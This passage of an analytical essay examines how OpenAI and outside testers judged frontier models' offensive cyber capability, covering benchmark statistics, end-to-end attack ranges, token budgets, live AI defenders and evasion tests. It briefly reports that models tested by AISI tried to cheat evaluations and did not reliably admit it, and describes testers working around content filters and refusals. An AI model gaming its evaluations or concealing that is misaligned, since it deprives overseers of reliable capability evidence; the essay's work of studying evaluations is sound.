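or about 3.2 percentage points. The gap is smaller than that. The uncertainty about the difference between two such scores is larger still, about 4.5 points. Two equally capable models would show a gap of at least this size in the newer one's favor more than a quarter of the time. For a three-point gap to reach two standard errors, OpenAI would have needed about 900 runs per model, or roughly 27 per challenge.

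The runs are not fully independent, because three of them use the same challenge. If each model nearly always solves some challenges and nearly always fails the others, repeating the test would give almost the same score, and the three extra successes could be a real improvement. But that improvement might be a single challenge that GPT-5.2-Codex failed three times and GPT-5.3-Codex solved three times. Solving one more web application challenge would be little evidence that a model has become consistent enough for large-scale attacks.

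An average success rate is also an imperfect measure of consistency. A model that always solves the same 90% of challenges and never solves the rest would score 90%, as would a model with a 90% chance of solving any challenge on each attempt. But the first is completely reliable on the targets it can handle, and an attacker could learn which ones those are. The share of challenges solved in all three runs would be a better measure, at 90% for the first model and about 73% for the second. OpenAI had the data to calculate this for both GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex but reported the average.

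The other two tests show even less about consistency. On the range, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model that succeeds in only 5% of trials has a 56% chance of passing, so a pass doesn't show that the model is reliable. Two models that both succeed in 5% of trials would also get different results on a scenario about half the time by chance, which may be why GPT-5.2-Codex failed two scenarios that its predecessor had passed. The CTF score has the same limitation.

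So OpenAI's evidence about consistency came almost entirely from 34 web applications, with flaws that its own experts considered relatively straightforward.

### How consistent does an attacker need to be?

Consistency does matter to attackers who have to stay hidden. If every failed attempt set off an alarm, a model with a 90% success rate would have about a 35% chance of getting through ten attempts unnoticed, and a model with an 87% success rate would have about a 25% chance. Neither would be much use for a long, quiet campaign. A model would need a success rate of 98.6% to have an even chance of succeeding 50 times in a row. If OpenAI had strictly applied its statement that even occasional mistakes are incompatible with High, it would have placed GPT-5.3-Codex below the threshold too.

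Attackers who don't mind being noticed need much less consistency. Someone who attacks a thousand poorly monitored websites would break into about 870 of them with one model and 900 with the other. Failures also cost little. Irregular calculated that GPT-5.2-Codex cost an average of $5.90 in computing fees for each success on its vulnerability challenges, including the failed runs. Both models are consistent enough for this kind of attack, and so was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with 80%. OpenAI's description of the skill includes such attacks, because it refers to scaling damage "and/or" avoiding discovery, but its argument for placing the earlier models below High works only for attacks that need to avoid discovery.

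The range provided better evidence of progress. Excluding the scenario that OpenAI repaired, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the remaining 14 and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 7. Their results differed on five scenarios, all of which the newer model passed. If the two models had been equally capable, the chance of the newer one doing better on all five would have been 1 in 32. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already passed two of the five, so part of the gain was a return to earlier performance, but no earlier model had passed the other three.

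OpenAI also found that during the range tests the model could reliably handle unstable connections and recover from setbacks over long operations. This finding is relevant to consistency, but it is a qualitative judgment rather than a score. The February verdict seems justified, though more because the model could complete harder attacks than because it made fewer mistakes on easy ones.

### Thresholds without numbers

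OpenAI did not state the thresholds for the three tests as numbers in the text of any of the three cards. Readers can work out roughly where they were by comparing the verdicts, if we assume that OpenAI didn't move them:

- **CTF challenges:** GPT-5.1-Codex-Max missed the threshold with 76%, so it must be higher than that. GPT-5.2-Codex must have reached it or come extremely close, because GPT-5.3-Codex got the same result and passed.
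- **CVE-Bench:** GPT-5.2-Codex missed the threshold with 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex passed with 90%, so it lies between those scores.
- **Cyber range:** GPT-5.3-Codex passed with 12 of 15 scenarios. It is unclear whether GPT-5.2-Codex missed this threshold with 8, because OpenAI mentioned only consistency as its shortcoming.

The weak point is the assumption that the thresholds stayed the same. OpenAI's framework requires it to set them before testing, which should stop it from adjusting them to get the verdict it wants. But outsiders can't check this unless OpenAI publishes the thresholds in advance. There is no evidence that OpenAI moved one. Still, when a model misses a threshold by at most three points on a test with a standard error of about three points, the threshold's exact value and when OpenAI set it matter a great deal.

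Publishing the numbers might lead developers to aim for a score just below the threshold, and it could give a false impression of precision. These drawbacks seem small compared with the benefit of letting outsiders check a verdict based on the score.

### Mowshowitz's objection

Mowshowitz objected to the rule itself when OpenAI first published it. He argued that if a model excels at every test its developer gives it, the developer should either treat it as at least High or use harder tests. He thought the November scores left only those two options.

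OpenAI could fairly have replied that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not excelled at every test, because it had missed two of the thresholds. A score of 80% may look impressive and still be too low for the purpose. But Mowshowitz could not check this without the numbers. OpenAI had also weakened its case by adding that passing would not have been enough anyway, which made it sound as if no score would ever lead to a High verdict.

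In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High after it passed all three tests, without waiting for further proof. Mowshowitz praised the decision in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and summed up the principle: "If you don't know that it isn't High, then it is High." By then he and OpenAI agreed on what to do when a model passes every test, but they still disagreed on what score should count as a pass.

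The "not sufficient" part of the rule therefore determined none of the three verdicts. In both November and December, OpenAI placed a model below High because it had failed a test the company considered necessary. In February, a model passed every test and OpenAI treated it as High. "Not sufficient" affected only the wording of the February verdict, because OpenAI said it could not rule out High instead of saying the model was High.

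### Why no score could establish High

Under OpenAI's rule, a model that falls short on any of the three tests is below High, but a model that excels on all three may or may not be High. Even a score of 100% on every test would not establish that a model is High. Making the tests harder doesn't change this as long as the developer still considers a pass insufficient.

Because passing the tests was necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, the tests alone could not settle whether a model that passed was High, and OpenAI needed a policy for those cases. In February 2026 it adopted a precautionary policy of treating a model that passes as High until someone rules out that it has reached that level.

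The words "not sufficient" matter less than they may seem to, because they apply to nearly every proxy test, and a developer can still decide what probability of danger is too high. Suppose that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would be 20 times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. The developer should apply the safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. The chance could easily be higher than that for a model that has just passed every relevant test, even without definitive evidence that the model is dangerous.

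The precautionary policy also has drawbacks. Some harmless models will get safeguards they don't need, which will burden the security researchers who use those models. Once the tests are saturated, every capable successor will be treated as High by default, and the developer will learn little about how far above the threshold it is.

A developer can also move from treating a model as having reached a level as a precaution to concluding that it has, if it finds stronger evidence. OpenAI later did this at the Critical level. At first it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and after more testing it concluded that Astra had. To reach that conclusion, OpenAI had to treat some evidence as sufficient, which its rule for the three High tests did not allow.

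OpenAI did not apply the precautionary principle everywhere. Its framework lists safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend, among the requirements for large-scale internal use of a High cyber model. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it had meant this requirement to apply only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Mowshowitz considered the wording clear and thought OpenAI had broken its own rules. He also pointed out that, even on OpenAI's reading, the company could not rule out that the model was highly autonomous. By the principle it had just applied to hacking, OpenAI should have assumed that the model was.

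## The argument from missing end-to-end ability

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 because the model had passed all three of the company's tests. The same model failed every long attack scenario that Irregular tried it on. Results like this support a common argument for placing a model below a threshold, which is that a model may be good at the separate tasks in an attack and still be unable to carry one out from end to end.

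OpenAI used a version of this argument in July, when it placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical. OpenAI said Sol could find vulnerabilities and build pieces of exploits but was "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets".

### How small errors add up

The argument has a sound mathematical basis because errors compound over a long attack. If a model succeeds at each of 32 independent steps with probability p and a single failure ends the attempt, it completes the attack with probability p^32.

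| Success rate per step | Success rate over 32 steps | Chance of no success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 71% |
| 95% | 19% | 12% |
| 98% | 52% | Below 0.1% |
| 99% | 72% | Below 0.1% |

The same arithmetic shows how quickly the argument can stop holding. A tester who ran ten attempts would probably see no end-to-end successes from a model that completes each step 90% of the time, and about five from a model at 98%. Those two models would look fairly similar on a test of single steps.

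If a task has n steps and the error rate per step is ε, the overall success rate is roughly e^(−nε). Halving the error rate therefore raises the overall success rate to about its square root. For example, cutting the error rate from 5% to 2.5% raises the success rate over 32 steps from 19% to 44%.

The calculation also assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake, which is usually wrong. A much weaker model that succeeds at each step only 80% of the time would complete all 32 steps in fewer than 0.1% of attempts if it got one try per step. If it notices its failures and can retry each failed step once, it completes all the steps in 27% of attempts, and with two retries, 77%. A model that recovers well can therefore succeed more often than a model that is more accurate at each step but recovers poorly.

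The steps also differ in difficulty. A model that cannot do one particular step will fail the full task every time, however reliable it is at the other 31. End-to-end scores will stay at zero until a newer model can do that step, and may then jump.

### Irregular's scenarios

Irregular measures single skills and whole operations separately. Its atomic challenges are well-defined tasks, each with a single objective, in network attacks, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion of security tools. In CyScenarioBench, the model has to combine several techniques, choose between options on incomplete evidence, keep track of what it has done and recover when something fails.

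GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in about 80% of attempts at the network and vulnerability challenges but solved none of the scenarios. Irregular called this a "composition gap" and attributed it to difficulty ordering and adapting techniques over a long task, since the model seemed to know the techniques themselves.

GPT-5.3-Codex did no better on the scenarios, although Irregular gave it web search and let it use its tools up to 1,000 times per run. It often started plausibly, for example by identifying a likely way in, but then lost coherence over several stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption was wrong.

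Its successors soon began to solve scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported results for GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. The table's final column is calculated from the published figures, on the assumption that Irregular attempted every scenario the same number of times.

| Model | Scenarios solved at least once | Average success rate | Average on the scenarios it solved |
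|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | None | 0% | n/a |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | None | 0% | n/a |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5 of 11 | 9% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 7 of 11 | 26% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7 of 11 | 28% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 9 of 10 | 59% | 66% |

The claim that OpenAI's models could not complete any of these scenarios was true in February, but the model the company released in March completed at least one. The next improvement was mostly in reliability. GPT-5.5 solved only two more scenarios than GPT-5.4, but its average success rate nearly tripled, and the average cost of a success fell by a factor of 2.7.

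Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concluded that Sol was still unreliable at carrying out many types of operation from end to end. That is a fair description of a model that fails more than half the time even on scenarios it can solve, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the model can't carry out those operations. A model with a 44% chance of success per attempt has an 82% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, so its unreliability matters little to an attacker who can tolerate two failures.

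Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for ten scenarios instead of eleven. On these ten, Sol solved six and averaged 27%, so the change of scenarios can't explain why Astra did so much better. Astra more than doubled Sol's average two months after OpenAI cited missing end-to-end ability in its July verdict.

The early zeros may also have understated what the models could do. Irregular noted that finding the limit of GPT-5.2-Codex's ability on the scenarios might require other tools and prompting methods. A model may therefore have an end-to-end capability that testers have not managed to elicit.

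It is also unclear how much of the composition gap came from a missing ability to plan. A model that succeeded at each task 80% of the time would complete a ten-task scenario in about 11% of attempts and a twenty-task scenario in about 1%. Errors on individual tasks could therefore account for much of the gap, although an atomic challenge isn't equivalent to one step of a scenario.

How long the argument holds depends on why models fail long operations. If small errors accumulate, models will get better at long operations as their individual skills improve, without any breakthrough in planning. If they lack a separate planning ability, better individual skills won't be enough. Irregular's figures don't show which explanation is right. Between Sol and Astra, the average on vulnerability challenges rose from 85% to 100% while the scenario average rose from 27% to 59%, but Astra could have improved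 at planning too.

### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, to measure whether a model could keep an attack going across a whole network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a 32-step attack on about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts inside the network without login credentials and has to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

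The weaknesses in the range are common ones, such as unpatched software, faulty settings and reused passwords. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how testers group the steps into nine milestones and score progress continuously, so an incomplete attempt still provides information. The paper reused such records to study the effect of larger budgets, up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

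Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, completing 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol completed 7 of 10 three months later.

| Model | When testers reported the result | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
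| GPT-5.5 | April to July 2026 | 1, 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7 of 10 |

Published counts of GPT-5.5's completions range from one to three. OpenAI reported one completion in ten attempts in its card of 23 April. Soon afterward, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's result as two, a figure OpenAI also used in July. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported three completions.

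None of these accounts explains the difference. AISI had access to two versions of GPT-5.5 before its release, one with fewer refusals, so it may have combined the results differently. It may also have repeated some attempts or changed how it scored them. Better elicitation alone wouldn't explain why the figure went back down to two in July.

The difference matters less than it seems, because ten attempts give only a rough estimate. A model with a true success rate of 20% would complete one, two or three of them 77% of the time. If GPT-5.5 and Sol were equally capable, a gap in Sol's favor as large as 7 successes to 2 would occur about 3% of the time, and one as large as 7 to 3 about 9% of the time. Sol is probably better, but the evidence isn't overwhelming. The improvement since GPT-5.4, which completed none of its ten attempts, is too large to be luck.

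A count of completed attempts can also hide progress. Before Mythos Preview, the best model on this range was Claude Opus 4.6, which completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. It never completed all 32, so counting only completions would have given it the same score as a model that completed no steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. A rise in the average number of steps is a warning that the first completion may be close.

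Whether a model finishes also depends on its token budget. A model attempting The Last Ones can keep working after a mistake until it runs out of tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens and expected it to do better with more. A run of that size cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A failure on the range shows that a model did not complete the attack within that budget, which a well-funded attacker could easily exceed.

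The argument can stop holding even without a new model release. The version of Mythos Preview that completed 6 of 10 attempts was a later checkpoint, or saved state, of the same model. AISI concluded that such updates could meaningfully change estimates of what the best models can do. A developer that tests one checkpoint and then continues training would have to test the model again before relying on the earlier failures as evidence.

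AISI has been slower to publish new range results since then. None of the entries in AISI's list of blog posts from August to late October 2026 announced a new evaluation on its ranges.

### Shorter and more heavily protected ranges

Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, has only seven steps, but models first completed it later than The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both failed it. In May, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview became the first to succeed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

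This is hard to reconcile with the simple chain model. A model that completes 32 equally difficult steps 30% of the time succeeds at each about 96% of the time, so it should complete seven such steps about 77% of the time. Mythos Preview at first completed none of its attempts at Cooling Tower. The steps in Cooling Tower must be harder on average, or include at least one that the model couldn't do. The number of steps in a range is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty.

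Both models got stuck in the ordinary office network that leads to the control system, so they never reached the industrial part that sets the range apart. Their failures therefore didn't show that models were bad at attacking industrial equipment, and AISI warned against drawing that conclusion from Mythos Preview's result.

GPT-5.6 Sol also failed to complete Doing Life, a 23-step range with additional protection, including antivirus software on every machine. It reached step 21 in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 reached that step once. If the steps were equally difficult, the probability that none of those three attempts by Sol would finish the range would be below 1%. Either the last steps are unusually hard for Sol or it ran out of budget.

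In both cases, the result "not solved" is accurate but does not show how close Sol came. An attacker with a little expertise might finish the last steps without the model's help.

### Two ways to be High

A model can reach High either by automating whole operations or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Failure on a cyber range is evidence against only the first, so a lack of end-to-end ability is not enough to place a model below High.

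OpenAI placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High in December 2025. The model's complete failure on CyScenarioBench may be weak support for that verdict, because in the same evaluation it succeeded in 80% of attempts at vulnerability research and exploitation. Irregular thought it could reduce bottlenecks in that work, especially on well-defined tasks.

OpenAI could reply that its definition requires removing a bottleneck, not just reducing it, and that solving well-defined tasks falls short of automating the discovery of vulnerabilities. This may well be right, but it is an argument about how good the model was at vulnerability research, and the failed scenarios don't support it.

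By April, Irregular's assessment of GPT-5.5 closely matched the wording of the vulnerability condition. Irregular believed the model might remove some existing bottlenecks by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities, but it still saw limits to how well the model could use these abilities in real operations. These findings are compatible, because a model can reach High through vulnerability research while still being poor at running an attack. OpenAI was already treating its models as High by then, and had done so with GPT-5.3-Codex even though that model hadn't solved a single scenario.

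The definition of Critical has the same structure, and OpenAI mixed its two conditions when reasoning about GPT-5.5. The model had passed 14 of the 15 scenarios on OpenAI's internal range, so the range no longer provided much evidence that it couldn't run whole operations. OpenAI instead cited the model's poor results at finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities in other tests, and concluded that it could not yet devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks against hardened targets.

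This inference works only if a novel attack requires a new vulnerability, which it often doesn't. An attacker can combine known flaws, stolen passwords and faulty settings in a new way. Hardened targets have fewer of these weaknesses, so OpenAI's evidence is relevant, but it's weaker than a direct test of whether the model can plan and carry out such an attack.

OpenAI's later decision to rate Astra Critical was consistent with the "or" in the definition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the rating by citing the model's ability to find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. Astra received this rating even though it failed about four in ten attempts at Irregular's scenarios and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

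### What a person can add

End-to-end tests measure what a model can do alone, but many attackers would work with the model. According to the Astra card, security researchers normally direct an AI agent's work, contribute ideas, point the agent at a part of the target they know well and stop it from following dead ends. GPT-5.3-Codex was bad at these things in Irregular's scenarios, so a competent partner could make up for much of what it lacked.

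Suppose again that a model has a 95% success rate at each of 32 steps. On its own it completes 19% of attacks. But it makes only 1.6 mistakes per attack on average (32 × 0.05), and if a person corrects each one, the pair can complete every attack. If each correction takes an hour, the person spends an average of 1.6 hours on an operation that would take an expert 20 hours alone, so they could run about twelve operations in those 20 hours. A model can therefore remove a bottleneck to scaling attacks while failing most of them by itself.

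The example assumes that the person notices each mistake and knows how to correct it, which a complete beginner often couldn't do. People with moderate skill probably gain the most, because they can recognize a dead end but don't know enough to carry out every step alone. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 substantially helped novices and moderately skilled operators, and sometimes completed tasks requiring knowledge that most experts don't have.

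A model's lack of end-to-end ability is more reassuring about unsupervised attacks than about attacks that a person directs. A model that can't sustain an operation is unlikely to carry out a major attack on its own initiative, and a beginner can't give it a target and wait. Those risks are important, but a developer that rules them out still has to consider skilled attackers who use the model for part of the work.

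### Orchestration and staying undetected

Defenders of the argument can reply that a lack of these abilities did limit past attackers. OpenAI's review of severe incidents, on which it based its three-skill scheme, supported this view, and in July the company described severe harm as the result of a chain of successful steps. If so, a model that helps with a few tasks may lead to more small attacks without making a catastrophic one much more likely.

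Without a list of those incidents, outsiders can't check how often a lack of orchestration stopped an attacker. The reply is more convincing for staying undetected. A person can correct a bad plan and have the model try again, but can't undo an alarm that defenders have already seen. Recovery makes a large difference in the chain calculation, but it is much less useful once someone is responding to the attack.

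Models improved far less at evasion than at running whole scenarios. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 49% of attempts at Irregular's evasion challenges in December 2025, GPT-5.3-Codex in 53%, GPT-5.5 in 54% and Sol in 56%. Irregular tested Astra and Sol side by side in September, and they scored 52% and 51%. Irregular may have changed the challenges or the tools between these tests, but there is no sign of a large improvement. If an operation required passing five independent challenges like these, a model with a 54% chance of passing each would succeed only about 5% of the time.

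The evasion results are the best remaining support for the argument. But attackers don't always need to stay hidden, particularly on unmonitored networks. After GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones once, AISI judged that the result "may indicate" an ability to attack at least small company networks with weak security, where the attacker already had access. It was more definite about Sol, which completed the test seven times, and judged that the model could carry out such attacks when directed to.

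These conclusions are cautious and do not extend to the "reasonably hardened targets" in OpenAI's definition of High. They do support a concern about scale, because a cheap model could attack many weakly protected networks. But the attacker would still have to gain access to each one, and many small intrusions might never add up to the severe harm that OpenAI's thresholds are meant to prevent.

Developers also can't control every model that acquires this ability, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. If that gap stayed the same, an open-weight model would match Sol's July performance by about February 2027. AISI cautioned that its results don't predict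 whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring.

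## The argument that the tasks are unrealistic

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol could usually finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Results like that make it harder to argue that models can't put the steps of an attack together, but a developer can still object that a real network would be harder to attack.

### What the tests leave out

When OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in November 2025, it listed the weaknesses of its three tests. Each is a reason to think a model could do well on the test and still fail against a real target.

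Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges follow prescripted attack paths and test technical skills in isolation. A real attacker also has to plan a campaign, deceive people, make the activity look normal and adapt when defenders respond. According to OpenAI, these are the abilities that turn a single exploit into an operation that can grow and survive setbacks. CVE-Bench contains only web applications, so a high score is weak evidence of skill against other targets.

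OpenAI's cyber range was more realistic, but it had no defenses or monitoring that might have interrupted the model. It also had fewer irrelevant details to distract a model from the best route than a network that people have used for years. AISI described a related problem with its own ranges, which don't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. A model that succeeds by trying everything will do well on these ranges, but defenders might quickly stop it on a real network.

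Models can also pass by exploiting the test itself. Every model that UK AISI checked for this kind of cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably report it when asked. Some shortcuts would also work on a real network, but a flaw in the testing software would not help an attacker. A pass that relies on such a flaw doesn't show that the model can do the task, though it may show another kind of skill.

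A weakness in one test matters less if another test covers it. For example, the cyber range tests whether a model can combine skills, which CTF challenges don't test. But none of OpenAI's three tests had active defenders in November 2025, so a model could have passed all of them without facing any.

### Tests that understate ability

Tests are also unrealistic in ways that make models look less capable than they are, such as limiting the number of tokens they can use. AISI tested GPT-5.5 with up to 50 million tokens per attempt on narrow tasks and up to 100 million on its ranges. According to OpenAI, performance was still rising at both limits, so the model would probably have scored higher with a larger budget.

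In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could benefit from inference budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Many older models stopped improving early, so a small budget barely lowered their scores. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget now added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

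AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A developer testing with the smaller budget would report that the model nearly always fails, but an attacker could use the larger one, which cost AISI an average of about $10 per run.

A fixed token budget affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the tokens a model needs for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens. Long tasks also most resemble real operations, so a developer that makes a test longer without raising the budget may understate ability even more.

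Extra computing power may help a model less against a defended network. AISI thinks it is most useful when a model can check its work and recover from mistakes. A model can retry freely on an undefended range, but on a network with active defenders, some of the extra attempts would reveal the attacker.

The software around a model also affects its score, as the tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max showed. In its own tests, OpenAI made full use of compaction, the model's feature for long tasks. Irregular tested the same version and had the necessary software, but had too little time to experiment with it.

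| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CTF challenges | 27% | 76% |
| OpenAI's range scenarios that both models attempted | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Irregular's challenges, without full use of compaction | 29 of 41 | 26 of 41 |

OpenAI's results show a large improvement over GPT-5, but Irregular's show none. Compaction may not explain the whole difference, because the two organizations used different tasks. Compaction would also have helped little on challenges short enough to fit in one context window. Still, Irregular's result is poor evidence that the model lacked an ability, because showing that requires testers to get the best performance they can. OpenAI disclosed the problem, but the Safety Advisory Group still reviewed Irregular's low scores as part of the evidence before placing the model below High.

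Refusals can lower scores too. Dawson and Wood (2026), in *StealthBench*, first ran GPT-5.6 Sol through an outside provider, whose content filter stopped the model from taking any action in 50 of 70 runs. They then got usable results through OpenAI's own service, with special access for security work, but had to turn off the model's reasoning to make it work with their tools. They excluded Claude Opus 5 because it refused every time. An attacker who got around the refusals, or stole the model, would have a more capable system than the one in the test. To avoid this problem, OpenAI gave the British and American government testers a version of GPT-5.5 that refused less often.

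### How much a realism gap can prove

Passing an unrealistic test, like passing a saturated one, is weaker evidence of danger because more models without the capability also pass. But the test's lack of realism isn't evidence that a model lacks the capability. The table again assumes, for illustration, a 30% chance that a model is capable and a 95% pass rate for capable models.

| Share of incapable models that pass | Probability that a model is capable after it passes |
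|---|---|
| 10% | 80% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 95% | 30% |

At most, the tasks' lack of realism makes a pass uninformative, which leaves the probability that the model is capable unchanged. A pass could lower that probability only if incapable models passed more often than capable ones, which would be very strange.

A failure is likewise weaker evidence when poor elicitation makes a test harder than it should be. If a small token budget made half of the capable models fail the test in the first row, a failure would cut the probability that the model is capable only to about 19%, instead of 2%. A developer that discounts passes because the tasks are unrealistic should therefore also discount failures when elicitation is poor. OpenAI discounted only passes under its "necessary but not sufficient" rule for High.

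Another problem is that a developer can call any test unrealistic, since every test differs from a severe attack in some way. Unless the developer decides in advance which differences matter, it can respond each time a model passes a test by naming other features that the test lacks.

OpenAI acted on some of its own objections. By November 2025, it had added a range scenario with some distractions, which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed. By April 2026, it had added another that temporarily locks the model out if it sets off too many defenses at once. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed this scenario, but GPT-5.5 passed at least once in 16 attempts. OpenAI still placed GPT-5.5 below Critical, on other grounds. That was reasonable, since one success against simple defenses is far from what Critical requires. But the objection that the tests lacked defenses had become weaker within five months.

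The objection would be much more convincing if testers ran the same attack with and without the missing feature and measured how far the model's score fell.

### Ranges with live defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) measured the effect of active defense. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked four simulated networks, first with no defenders and then with AI agents defending them. In the two smaller-scale tests, the attacker had 60 minutes to collect flags. In the other two, which came from a company that runs exercises for armed forces and governments, the researchers counted the machines the attacker took over. The table shows the results when the defenders also used Opus 4.6.

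| Network | No defender | One machine defended | Whole network defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 flags | No flags |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 flags | No flags |
| Technology company | 11 machines in 4 h 11 min | Not tested | 6 machines in 12 h 9 min |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | 16 machines in about 48 h, over five sessions | Not tested | No machines in 6 h 53 min |

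Developers are therefore right that undefended ranges can make models look more dangerous than they are. The size of the effect is less certain, because the defenders had advantages that many real defenders lack. On the two professional ranges, they knew the whole network, had administrator passwords and started 30 minutes before the attacker. On the 30-machine network, they stopped the attack by making every server unreachable, which few companies could do without halting their own operations.

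The result for the healthcare provider and government agency also exaggerates the difference between the undefended and defended attacks. The undefended attack lasted about 48 hours in total, while the researchers ended the defended one after less than seven. The attacker took over only three machines in its first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours. Over a few hours, the difference is three machines to none, much smaller than 16 to none. The researchers also ran only one defended attack with this defender.

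The result on the technology company's network is evidence against the view that active defense would stop these models. The attack took three times as long with a defender, but the attacker still gained control of the network's central accounts. When the researchers replaced the defender with a smaller model, the attacker took over 11 machines in 4 hours and 45 minutes, about the same as with no defender. The attacker, Opus 4.6, had never finished The Last Ones and was weaker than models released later in 2026.

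Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that a range with AI defenders won't saturate, because the defenders improve along with the attackers. But if both sides improved equally, the attacker's score would stay the same even as the attacker became better at breaking into networks with ordinary defenses, which is the change a developer most needs to see. To judge a model against a capability threshold, testers would need to run every model against the same defenders.

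Most ranges also lack automated security products. *BypassGym* (Yuan, 2026) tested five lightweight models against six real products that protect individual computers. The most successful model got past them in 17 of 18 runs, and one product that Yuan singled out for its resistance failed to stop 5 of 15 runs. The models received feedback on what the products had detected, and their task was much narrower than staying hidden throughout an operation. Even so, the results make it risky to assume that ordinary security software would stop a frontier model.

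Dawson and Wood tried to measure how discreetly models work. Eight models attempted 14 tasks, and a panel of three AI judges decided whether the model had avoided exposing itself. The models solved the task in 68% of runs, but both solved it and passed the judges' review in only 44%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did both in 54% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did both in 35%.

These results don't establish that models would get caught on a real network, because the instructions didn't ask the models to be discreet. They show what models tend to do rather than what they can do, and an attacker would give different instructions. Some of the criteria, such as not destroying the target's data, have more to do with good conduct in authorized testing than with avoiding detection. Dawson and Wood also had no human experts check the judges' decisions.

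There is less evidence about how clutter on a network affects an AI attacker. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested automated defenders on a range with and without simulated users, whose everyday activity makes an attack harder to pick out. The same design could show how much clutter slows down an AI attacker, or whether it helps by hiding the attack.

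### Ability and real-world harm

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that even a realistic hacking test would miss much of the risk, which also depends on how often attackers would use a model's abilities and how much harm they would do with them. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it saves money, lets them attack more targets at once, requires little expertise or helps them avoid defenses. The harm depends on who the attackers are, and on whether the tool makes new kinds of attack possible or enables attacks by people who could not have carried them out before.

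Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to steal information or money. Language models write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. An industry group's phishing count fell sharply when a provider of free web addresses shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing the emails was probably never what limited phishing, though they acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

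Lukošiūtė and Swanda also asked three models from 2023 and 2024 for help with 100 small technical tasks like those attackers face. The models agreed to help at least 90% of the time and answered 33% to 55% of the prompts correctly. They still rated the risk as moderate, because the models sped up known techniques without making attacks much cheaper or enabling complete beginners to carry them out.

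Their argument is relevant to OpenAI's High threshold, which a model reaches by removing "existing bottlenecks". Testers can't tell whether a model has removed them without knowing what holds attackers back. The argument is much less relevant to the Critical threshold, which OpenAI defines by what a model can do without human help, so a model could meet it before any criminal had used the model.

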